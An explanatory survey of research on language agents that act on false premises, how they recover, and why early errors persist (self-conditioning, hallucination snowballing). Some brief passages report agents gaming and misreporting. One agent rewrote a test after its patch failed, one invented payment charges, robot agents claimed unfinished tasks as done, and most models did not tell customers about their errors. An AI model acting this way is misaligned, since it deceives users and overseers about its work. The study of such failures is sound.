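# Training agents to recover after acting on a false premise

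## What is a false premise in an agent's trajectory, and what counts as recovery?

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task one action at a time. The model reads what has happened so far, writes an action such as a shell command or a mouse click, and receives the result before choosing the next action. People use such agents to fix software, operate websites and control robots. Agents often correct their own mistakes, but a wrong belief causes particular trouble when the agent adopts it early, acts on it, and then bases later steps on it. Researchers are trying to train agents to recover from this, partly with methods from robotics.

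*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software issues that at least one of three coding tools had failed to fix. One was a calculation that crashed in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The error report pointed to `radsimp.py`, where a function tried to read the first element of an empty tuple (a list with no values). The coding tool edited `radsimp.py`, but the fault was in another file, `sqrtdenest.py`, which should never have passed on the empty tuple. Suppose the tool now runs the test and it still fails. The tool can keep patching `radsimp.py` or reconsider whether that is the right file.

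### The loop and its state

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the agent's loop compactly. Let $g$ be the goal and $o_0$ the first observation, and let $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ be the reasoning, action and observation of step $i$. After $t$ steps the record is

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

and the agent draws its next action from

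$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

A step is one action together with the observation that follows it. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, and the prefix is the part completed so far. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns the goal and the prefix into the next action. Here it is a trained language model.

A language agent reads its own earlier words, so if it writes "the bug is in `radsimp.py`" at step 3, that sentence is part of the input to step 4 and normally to every later step. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into the record and the world. The record is everything the agent can read about the run, and the world is the files, database rows and other things that its actions have changed. The two can disagree. The paper examines 1,350 runs of a task in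 which agents fill a grid with values they look up. In 1,074 of them the agent declared the task done, and in 393 of those the world held a wrong value that the record confirmed as set.

The agent also sees only part of the world at any time, which is why *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the agent's task as a decision problem in which the true state is hidden. In the SymPy run, `sqrtdenest.py` is on the disk from the start, but the agent has not opened it.

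### How training shapes what the agent does next

Behaviour cloning trains a student model to predict the actions of an expert, either a person or a stronger model, on the expert's own trajectories. For language models, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, treat each expert step as one training example, with the history so far as the input and the expert's next thought and action as the target. They keep only trajectories whose final patch passes the tests, which is a common filter. A demonstration of the SymPy fix would teach the student what to do after opening `sqrtdenest.py`, but it would teach what to do with three useless edits in `radsimp.py` only if the expert had made the same mistake.

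Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model attempts the task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the run, based only on tests of the final environment. The model does encounter its own wrong files during training, but the reward doesn't identify the step where the run went wrong. A failed run with one bad assumption followed by forty good steps gets the same 0 as a run with forty steps of nonsense.

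An off-distribution state is a situation unlike those in the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explained why such states are a hazard for behaviour cloning. The student trains on states that the expert visits, but after a single mistake it may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations, and further mistakes can follow. Lauffer and colleagues add that a language agent can go off-distribution in its own text as well as in its environment. In one of their runs, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. A stronger model then took over with the same history and found and fixed the bug.

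### Slips and false premises

A false premise is a belief about the task or the environment that is wrong and that the agent has already acted on, such as "The bug is in `radsimp.py`" when the bug is elsewhere. "Belief" here means something that the agent's text asserts or its actions presuppose, and it implies nothing about an inner life. A slip, by contrast, is a wrong action with no wrong belief behind it. For example, if the agent types `pytset` for `pytest`, the shell returns "command not found", the agent retypes the command, and nothing later depends on the typo.

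It matters that the agent has acted on the belief, because false beliefs alone are common. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 76,537 checkable claims about the code and the task from the reasoning of four models over 400 runs. At least 9.6% of the claims were false, and 205 of the 212 successful runs contained at least one false claim. Some did no harm because the agent soon read something that corrected them. For example, one model guessed which method it needed, then opened the existing tests in the next step and found the right one. Other false claims concerned code that the patch never used. Still, 127 of the 188 incorrect patches traced back to false claims, though only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs led to an incorrect patch. When the researchers corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its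 patch, the agent fixed the matching defect 89% of the time.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "false premise" for acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment. Its annotators marked the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents using models from 2025. False premises were the largest class, at 30.7%. In one run, the agent tried to create a folder with administrator rights and got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the program `sudo` is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to write there and created the folder in the wrong place, though with the correct access rules. The study counts misread output (4.4%) and ignored contrary evidence (4.1%) separately. Many of those errors would also be false premises under the definition above, so 30.7% is probably too low.

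A slip can turn into a false premise when the agent misreads its result. In another of these runs, a command to change directory failed without any message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first error appeared only at step 23.

A false premise is harmful because the agent can keep making edits that would be reasonable if the premise were true. In the SymPy run, the agent adds a guard to `radsimp.py` so that an empty tuple no longer causes a crash. The test then fails further on, with a wrong value. If the bug were in `radsimp.py`, the obvious next steps would be to change what the guard returns and then to add a special case. A reviewer who accepted the premise would find little to object to in these edits, but none of them touches the call in `sqrtdenest.py`.

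Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did after the point from which no run recovered. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem, with a median of 21 further steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Liu and colleagues saw agents produce near-identical patches that differed in a variable name. They also describe an agent that rewrote the test when its patch failed.

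Choosing the wrong file is a convenient example of a false premise, but it is no longer typical of stronger agents. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), 56.3% of the unresolved runs of a 30-billion-parameter model failed at finding the right file, while a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family mostly found the right lines but wrote a bad patch. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that as many as 81% of one agent's failed patches edited the right file. The remaining false premises are harder to spot. In the claims that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, the most common error was naming a real piece of code but misstating what it does.

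### The four parts of recovery

An agent recovers from a mistake when its own later steps bring it back to a state from which it completes the task. Duan and colleagues require less for what they call self-recovery. The agent has to resolve the local error without outside help, whether or not it then finishes the task.

To recover from a false premise, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to the premise, discard the premise and everything based on it, and repair the environment. An agent that re-examined its assumption in the SymPy run might do the following.

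| What the agent does | Part of recovery |
|---|---|
| Runs the test after its edit and takes the continued failure as a sign that something is off | Noticing |
| Asks why the function received an empty tuple at all, and follows the call back to `sqrtdenest.py` | Tracing |
| Writes that the bug is not in `radsimp.py`, and drops both its plan for more guards and its earlier note that the crash is fixed | Withdrawing |
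| Reverts its edits to `radsimp.py` | Repairing |

It can then add the missing check in `sqrtdenest.py` and run the test again.

Agents can fail at any of these points. Noticing a sign of trouble helps little if the agent explains it away. *LEAF* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, looked at cases in which GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 claimed to have finished a task but had not. In 69% of these cases, the agent had noticed an anomaly and explained it as normal. In one run, Opus 5.5 noticed that the robot's descent kept stalling, assumed that the cube it held had reached the floor of a box, and let go. It then reported that the cubes were resting flat, but two of them were lying on the box's transparent lid.

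Duan and colleagues found no identifiable moment when the agent recognized its error in 172 of the 725 self-recoveries they recorded. In their example, an agent flips uselessly between two product pages and then picks the right product. An agent can recover this way when continuing the task is enough to correct the lapse. This is harder to imagine for the SymPy run, where the agent has edits to undo.

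Agents that repair the wrong problem fail at tracing. They know that something is broken but misjudge the cause. *LEAF* tested diagnosis separately from execution. Fresh agents started from the same failed attempts, and the researchers either told them only that the attempt had failed or gave them the measured error, the hidden cause, or the fix. Naming the hidden cause helped agents recover, so at least part of the difficulty was diagnosis.

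A change of plan is easy to mistake for the withdrawal of a false premise. A SymPy agent that announces a different approach and opens another function in `radsimp.py`, for example, has kept its premise. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical errors in long runs, counts a wrong claim as repaired only when the agent explicitly retracts or corrects it. When the trouble comes from the environment, retrying the same query or reloading the same page does not count as a new strategy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows why such strictness is useful. It examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them some response followed the error, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form.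 The sample included only failed runs, which excludes successful withdrawals by design, and a language model annotated the runs with no human check on agreement.

Correcting the text leaves the files unchanged, so the environment has to be repaired separately. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this at 319 points where an agent had just stored a wrong value. They left the wrong value in place and rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have stored the right one. Models continuing from the rewritten record got 44% of the next few values right, against 50% with the record untouched. Adding a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, against 51% for an empty note of the same length. Much of that benefit came from the note containing the correct value, although the falsified record also contained it and still lowered accuracy.

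### Prevention, rollback, restarting and irreversible mistakes

An agent that reads the calling function before its first edit can avoid acting on a false premise about it, but this is prevention, not recovery. A higher success rate after training does not by itself show that the model learned to recover, because a model that adopts fewer false premises will finish more tasks even if it is no better at dropping the ones it does adopt.

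In a rollback, the software around the agent restores a saved copy of the run. This resets both the agent's record and its environment, so the agent has nothing to withdraw or repair. An agent that itself decides to revert its files is doing part of its own recovery, and Duan and colleagues count it that way. Rollback helps only if the saved copy predates the false premise and the agent does not adopt the premise again. In their study of multi-agent failures, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated the error.

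Restarting throws away the whole attempt, including the good work. It can succeed, but the new SymPy agent will see the same error report pointing to the same file.

An agent cannot undo some mistakes. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data, and the move then fails. Payments and messages to the wrong person are similarly hard to undo because they take effect outside the agent's control. The agent can still notice such a mistake, trace it and withdraw the premise, but the only repair left is to limit the damage and report it.

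The SymPy edits are at the other extreme, since one command can revert them. Most cases lie somewhere between, and whether recovery is possible then depends on the agent as well as the state. Ross and colleagues describe a favourable case in which the expert takes over after the student's mistake and within a few steps reaches states close to those it would have reached anyway. The student may be unable to do this. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they saw no recovery from it, and do not claim that recovery was impossible. In the run from Lauffer and colleagues, where the student searched for 29 turns, its error could easily have been given that label, but a stronger model finished the task from the same state.

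## How often do agents recover without help?

Published recovery rates for language agents run from under 1% to 95%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as recovery. Some counted every mistyped command that an agent corrected. Others considered only mistakes that had already ruined a run, or required the agent to finish the task, undo the damage and tell the user.

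### Repairs in ordinary runs

Duan and colleagues counted how many of their errors agents repaired in runs that nobody had interfered with. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 trajectories in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or moved between desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and repaired 725 of them, about 52%, though they did not always finish the task afterward.

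Two language models independently annotated the errors. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent visibly recognized it (if it did), and what later evidence would show that it was gone. Three researchers then checked every annotation. When the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trajectory again and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels, which may have swayed them. Several failed attempts followed by a success count as one repaired error, so the repair rate is higher than it would be if each attempt were counted separately.

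On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. Some of the difference could come from which tasks each model got wrong, but on tasks where all three made errors, Sonnet 4.5 led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 64.4% to 43.8%. GPT-5 repaired only 32.8% of its errors on the web tasks, but the tasks and software were different, so the lower figure may have little to do with the model. All four models are now well behind the strongest ones.

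The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. This was a slip that was immediately visible on the screen. The overall recovery rate of 52% includes both slips like this one and actions based on false premises.

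Coding agents do better still on errors that a terminal reports. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. The agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in runs that passed and 73.5% in runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, at 87.0%. When a file lacked permission to run, agents fixed it 96% of the time, usually with one command. They recovered from only 16% of failures to look up a network address, which an agent often cannot fix. A language model labelled both the errors and the recoveries. Many of the error categories are things that a terminal reports, so a sensible-looking edit to the wrong file, as in the SymPy run, would be easy to miss.

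Small models do much worse on a similar measure. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks. It corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained one. Here too, a language model judged the runs.

### Repairing the error and finishing the task

Duan and colleagues also found that, in 727 trajectories containing errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none, and 18.0% when they repaired only some.

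Partial repair did no better than no repair, perhaps because a trajectory with only some errors repaired must contain at least two, while a trajectory with none repaired may contain just one. A single remaining error can also be enough to fail the task, even if the agent fixed the others. The 60.0% completion rate among fully repaired trajectories doesn't show that the repairs caused the completions, since an easy task makes both more likely. In the other 40%, the agent repaired every annotated error and still failed, so either the annotators missed something or the agent couldn't do the task anyway.

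An agent that has repaired one error might be better at repairing the next. Duan and colleagues looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent repaired the earlier error before the later one began. It repaired 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% when they were of a different type. When it repaired both errors, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

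They read this as experience carrying over within a run, but selection could explain it more simply. Every pair starts with an error that the agent was able to fix, so a second error of the same type is also of a type it can fix. The agent could therefore show a higher rate on the second error without learning anything from the first repair. Whatever it did learn also didn't prevent it from making the same type of mistake again.

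### Starting from runs that failed

Counting all repairs reveals little about the mistakes that make a run fail. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied only those mistakes in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, on tasks that typically took more than 60 steps. In each run, annotators found the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest one that the agent never undid and that made it fail a solvable task. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at up to six points, from immediately after the mistake to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue with its own history. The agent counted as recovered only if it met every requirement of the task.

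GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Kimi-K3 recovered from 12.0%, and none of the other three agents exceeded 4.6%. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the same tasks from a clean start.

These rates are compatible with the 52% in ReInBench because Hu and colleagues sampled only mistakes that the agent had already failed to fix once. If GPT 5.5 writes down a wrong total but then notices and corrects it, the run may succeed and never enter the sample. GPT 5.5's 21.7% is therefore its recovery rate on its hardest cases, and it comes from only 27 failed runs.

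When agents resumed immediately after a decisive mistake, they recovered mostly from misclicks, typing errors and similar slips. These slips made up 19% of the decisive mistakes but 33 of the 48 recoveries. No agent recovered unaided from a planning error. A bad plan often leaves a screen that looks normal. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and invented the charges. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. Across the failed runs, a mistake typically took 17 steps to surface, and in 60% of cases it surfaced only at the last step.

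Recovery also became less likely as the agent did more work on top of the mistake. At 25 steps, no agent recovered. By then the mistake was no longer in the 20 most recent screenshots, which were all the agent could see. The decline starts much sooner, however. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, tested agents on 1,216 cases from failed desktop runs. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake, and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. These rates are higher than those Hu and colleagues found, probably in part because the agents often took over from other agents, and a mistake that defeats one agent may be easy for another to fix.

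Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) starts agents after a whole failed attempt. Letta, a company that builds agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. For each failed attempt, Letta gave five stronger models the leftover files and the record of what GPT-4o-mini had done. The five averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the ordinary benchmark. Some of the drop may be because the remaining tasks were harder, since keeping only failed attempts removes tasks that GPT-4o-mini could solve.

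The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first from clean starts, with 34.8%, but third after failed attempts. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from clean starts but ranked first after failed attempts. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench* reports the same rise for GPT-5. Both rankings cover models from 2025 or earlier, and scores have risen since. By June 2026, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable had passed 83% from clean starts on a later version of Terminal-Bench, which uses a different task set.

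Letta's more durable result is that models did worst when given the damaged environment with the full history of earlier actions, and best when given the environment alone. Models given the environment and a summary of those actions fell in between. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model tends to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, except that here the errors were another model's.

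*LEAF*, the study of robot control, found by contrast that agents did better on a new attempt when they kept the history of their earlier ones than when they started with no memory. Those agents had failed at the task themselves. A record of failed attempts is useful to an agent that treats them as failures, but it may be less useful, or even harmful, to one that treats the old actions as a sound start.

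### Putting the computer back as it was

The figure of under 1% comes from *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether computer-use agents can restore an earlier state, a narrower goal than saving the task. The method, RETRACE, starts with a task the agent has completed. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds, to check that the environment behaves consistently. They choose a step in the run as the target and replay the actions up to that point. Then they have the same model steer the run off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long one.

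The agent now has up to ten steps to get back. To check whether it has, the researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The agent passes if those actions still complete the task and the screen matches the target. Comparing screenshots alone would miss hidden changes, such as an altered settings file.

The agents seldom returned to an earlier state without being asked. EvoCUA-32B, the best open model tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better but were still weak. Explicit instructions to return to the target raised the success rate by 17.86 points on average, so the agents had some ability to recover that they weren't using on their own.

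An agent that has opened the wrong menu can often reach its goal by another route, but RETRACE counts that as a failure because the agent never returned to the target. EvoCUA-32B's score of under 1% therefore doesn't measure how often it rescues a task. The instructions also helped the agent a great deal by telling it to go back and showing it which screen to return to. It only had to repair the error, not notice it or trace it.

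The two agents that gained least from the instructions, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had both received extensive extra training on computer tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on trajectories that only move forward may weaken an agent's ability to go back. This is plausible, but they compared different models rather than one model before and after such training. Hu and colleagues ran a before-and-after test on another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training on more successful runs raised its success from clean starts from 9.2% to 13.8% and left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Forward training didn't teach the model to recover, but its recovery rate was already so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected a decline.

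Accurate restoration would be worth having. Bang and colleagues took 83 desktop tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, rebuilt an earlier state for it, and let it try again from there. This worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only a few tries. When the agents had to do the restoring themselves, the results were mixed:

| Model | Task success without restoration | With restoration |
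|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

With only two runs per setting, and scores that varied by several points between runs for some models, even the direction of these changes is uncertain. But the trajectories show how a bad restoration can do damage. One agent believed it had returned to the point where a font menu was open, so it scrolled down to look for Times New Roman, but a terminal window covered the screen and there was no menu. The agent had replaced one false premise with another. A different agent found the pointer resting on an alignment button and clicked it without selecting the text. If a model seldom restores the right state, each further attempt is another chance to make such errors. EvoCUA-32B did worse when the researchers allowed it more attempts.

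### Wrong actions that return a success message

When an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system confirms the change just as it would for the right one. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (*SecondChance*, 2026) collected 129 errors, most of which likewise gave no warning, from ten open-weight models working in simulated phone, banking, personal and other apps. They restored the state that existed just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. If there was a simulated customer, the model also had to tell them about the error.

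The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, did all this in 16% of its runs. No other model exceeded 3%. The test is strict, and some errors had no possible fix. The researchers had demonstrated a fix for 37 of the 75 errors that GPT-6.1-sol faced. Even if all of its complete recoveries were among those 37, it would have recovered from about a third of them. When given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of the 37.

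Much of GPT-6.1-sol's lead over the other models came from admitting the error. On the customer-service tasks, it told the customer about the error in 74% of runs when it had no repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6% of runs, even when the researchers had told it that an earlier action was wrong.

In ReInBench, agents sometimes repaired every error and still failed the task. In the personal-app tasks, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own test of success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, and some of those 40 left a duplicate payment. Judging these agents by task success alone would miss the uncorrected errors.

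The robots in *LEAF* similarly neglected finished work. They marked a subgoal complete and moved on to the remaining objects. If a later movement disturbed the finished part, they seldom went back to check it, and they restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of such attempts. Carrying out a repair was a smaller problem for the strongest models. When told the hidden cause of a failed attempt, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 61% for the weaker Sonnet 5.5.

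### Where "rarely" fits

Recovery rates aren't always low, even when an agent must finish the task to count as recovered. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) resumed phone agents immediately after the first error in a run. On the larger of their two test sets, Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 61.5% of the tasks from that point, compared with 58.7% from a clean start. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 58.3%, compared with 61.5%, so the error made little difference to either model. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 49.0% to 29.5%.

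The errors were milder than those Hu and colleagues studied. Any action that failed to advance the task counted, including a useless tap, and the researchers excluded errors that no agent could recover from. The agents also took over before anyone had built on the mistake. Recovery depended on the software around the model, too. On the smaller, human-checked set, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of cases in a basic setup and 67.5% inside MobileRun, a framework for phone agents. A recovery rate "without help" therefore describes a model together with its software.

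Other researchers introduce the fault themselves. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tools fail while testing seven models. Success dropped in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 points. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let an action such as a payment go through but suppressed the confirmation. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with the fault, the models succeeded in 46.7% of them.

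These tests measure how an agent responds to faults it did not cause. It can still adopt a false premise afterwards. For example, an agent that sees no confirmation may conclude that the payment failed and pay again. In UndoBench, though, the surrounding software often did the retrying, so the result partly reflects a retry rule rather than a decision by the model.

Small open models rarely recover without help on most of these tasks, and open computer-use specialists rarely recover from their own failed runs. Strong models recover from misclicks, error messages and single wrong taps more often than that, but it is reasonable to say they rarely recover when the mistake looks like success or they have built on it for many steps. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6.1-sol recovered from between a sixth and a quarter of such cases, in tests that favoured hard errors or required more than finishing the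 task. None of these studies reports how many false premises a frontier agent acts on in ordinary work and how many of those it later drops, which is what we would need to know to settle the question for false premises.

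## Why does acting on a false premise make it harder to drop?

Suppose the SymPy agent writes that the bug is in `radsimp.py`, edits that file, and sees the test fail again. The failure is evidence against the premise, yet agents in this position often keep editing. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors lead it to make more. The other, from imitation learning theory, is that a model trained on experts who knew where to look may treat its own guess as if such an expert had made it, and so take the guess as evidence that the bug is there.

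### Errors in the record make later steps worse

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task so easy that a late failure could hardly come from a lack of skill. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running sum and reports the new total, with no written reasoning. The model doesn't have to plan, and all the information it needs is in its context. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (-31), the correct reports are 88 and 57.

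All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, though, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A small, constant chance of error on each turn would also eventually spoil most long runs, so the researchers scored each turn separately too. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it last reported, even if that total was already wrong. This score also fell, so the models were getting worse at the step itself.

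The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so that drop must come from length. It fell further when they planted more errors at the same length, so the additional drop must come from the errors.

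Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict likely text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals may be another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them learn from worked examples but also makes them more prone to continue a run of mistakes.

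### One error can persist without causing new ones

The SymPy agent's trouble is slightly different, since its later edits can be competent and still rest on the first mistake.

Serval (2026) isolated this kind of persistence in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, wrote a running count as it processed a ledger of 400 records. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's own lines so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' per-turn score, each of those later steps would be correct, since the model added one each time. The task required the model to carry its last count forward, which explains some of this persistence, but the model never recounted the records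 even though they were all still in the context.

Repeated outside corrections worked well. When Serval put a line stating the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A single correction was less reliable. In another test, irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count, and Serval gave one accurate reminder just after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the true count, four returned to it but later lost it again, and four returned to it and kept it to the end. In the other two, the count was right only briefly or the run ended too soon to tell.

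The count stayed correct for hundreds of steps unaided, while Sinha and colleagues' running sum soon went wrong. Serval attributes the difference to the sum's extra work, a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The ledger also gives slight evidence that self-conditioning doesn't explain all late errors. After step 200, the model became worse at recognizing repeated records even in runs where it had made no earlier mistake of any kind, though this rests on only five late errors on each of two machines.

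### Repeating a failed action

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, immediately after a failed tool call. Agent software normally adds the failed call and its error message to the record, then asks the model to continue. This made the models more likely to repeat the call. Measured against three alternative actions, the call's probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

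Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the wording of the call in the context. The error message made the models slightly more likely to repeat a tool call and, in a second set of tests, slightly less likely to repeat a faulty program. An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help.

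The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 probably overstates what happens in ordinary runs. Gumaan created the failed calls by damaging correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so the models were unlikely to write them at first. A call that an agent chose itself would start at a higher probability and have less room to rise.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). Their examples include an agent that kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They warn that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is subjective. Repetition in a failed run is also weak evidence of self-conditioning, because an agent that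 doesn't know how to do the task will repeat itself too.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier error does not always make later ones harder to repair. In the web and desktop runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents repaired 56.8% of the errors that came after one they had already repaired, compared with about 52% of all errors. Selection may explain the higher figure, as it may for the same-type pairs discussed earlier, but the agents were no worse at repairing errors when the record contained an earlier, repaired one. A record that shows a mistake and its repair may affect a model quite differently from one that shows only mistakes.

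### Do larger models get stuck more?

The idea that language models stick to their own mistakes predates most work on agents. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models answered "yes" or "no" with their first word more than 95% of the time, before explaining. When the answer was wrong, the explanation contained a false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it said no.

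In new conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. All the claims tested were false, so a general tendency to answer no would raise both figures. Even allowing for that, many of the false claims did not come from ignorance, since the models could reject them when nothing in the context depended on them.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. They got none of the senator questions wrong and at most 30% of the flight questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrong, its reasoning contained a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately. Reasoning first helped mainly by keeping the models from committing to a wrong answer.

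Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how model size affects the chance that one false claim leads to another in long factual answers. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance that a false claim would follow a true one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the largest. But a false claim made another false claim 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

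That is true in relative terms, but the larger model is still less likely to make a false claim, whether or not its previous claim was false. Multiplying out the figures gives the chance of a false claim after another false claim as about 0.80 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one. A first mistake raises the chance of another by about 21 percentage points in the larger model, compared with 6 in the small one. The same pattern holds over a whole answer. On one benchmark, the smallest model's false-claim rate rose by about a seventh, from 63% to roughly 72%, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rate more than doubled, from 11% to roughly 28%.

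Some of the link between neighbouring claims may also come from difficult passages, where several claims would be wrong whatever came before. Chakrabarti limited this problem by looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims, but a hard paragraph in a mostly easy answer would still produce clusters of false claims.

Within each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model was less likely to repeat a failed call, which appears to conflict with the other two studies of size. But Gumaan measured whether a model repeated an exact string, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, while Sinha and colleagues measured whether the next answer was right, in models up to several hundred times larger. A large model may repeat its failed command less often while still building on the mistaken idea behind it. Within the range of sizes tested, size alone did not remove the influence of past mistakes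 in any of the three studies.

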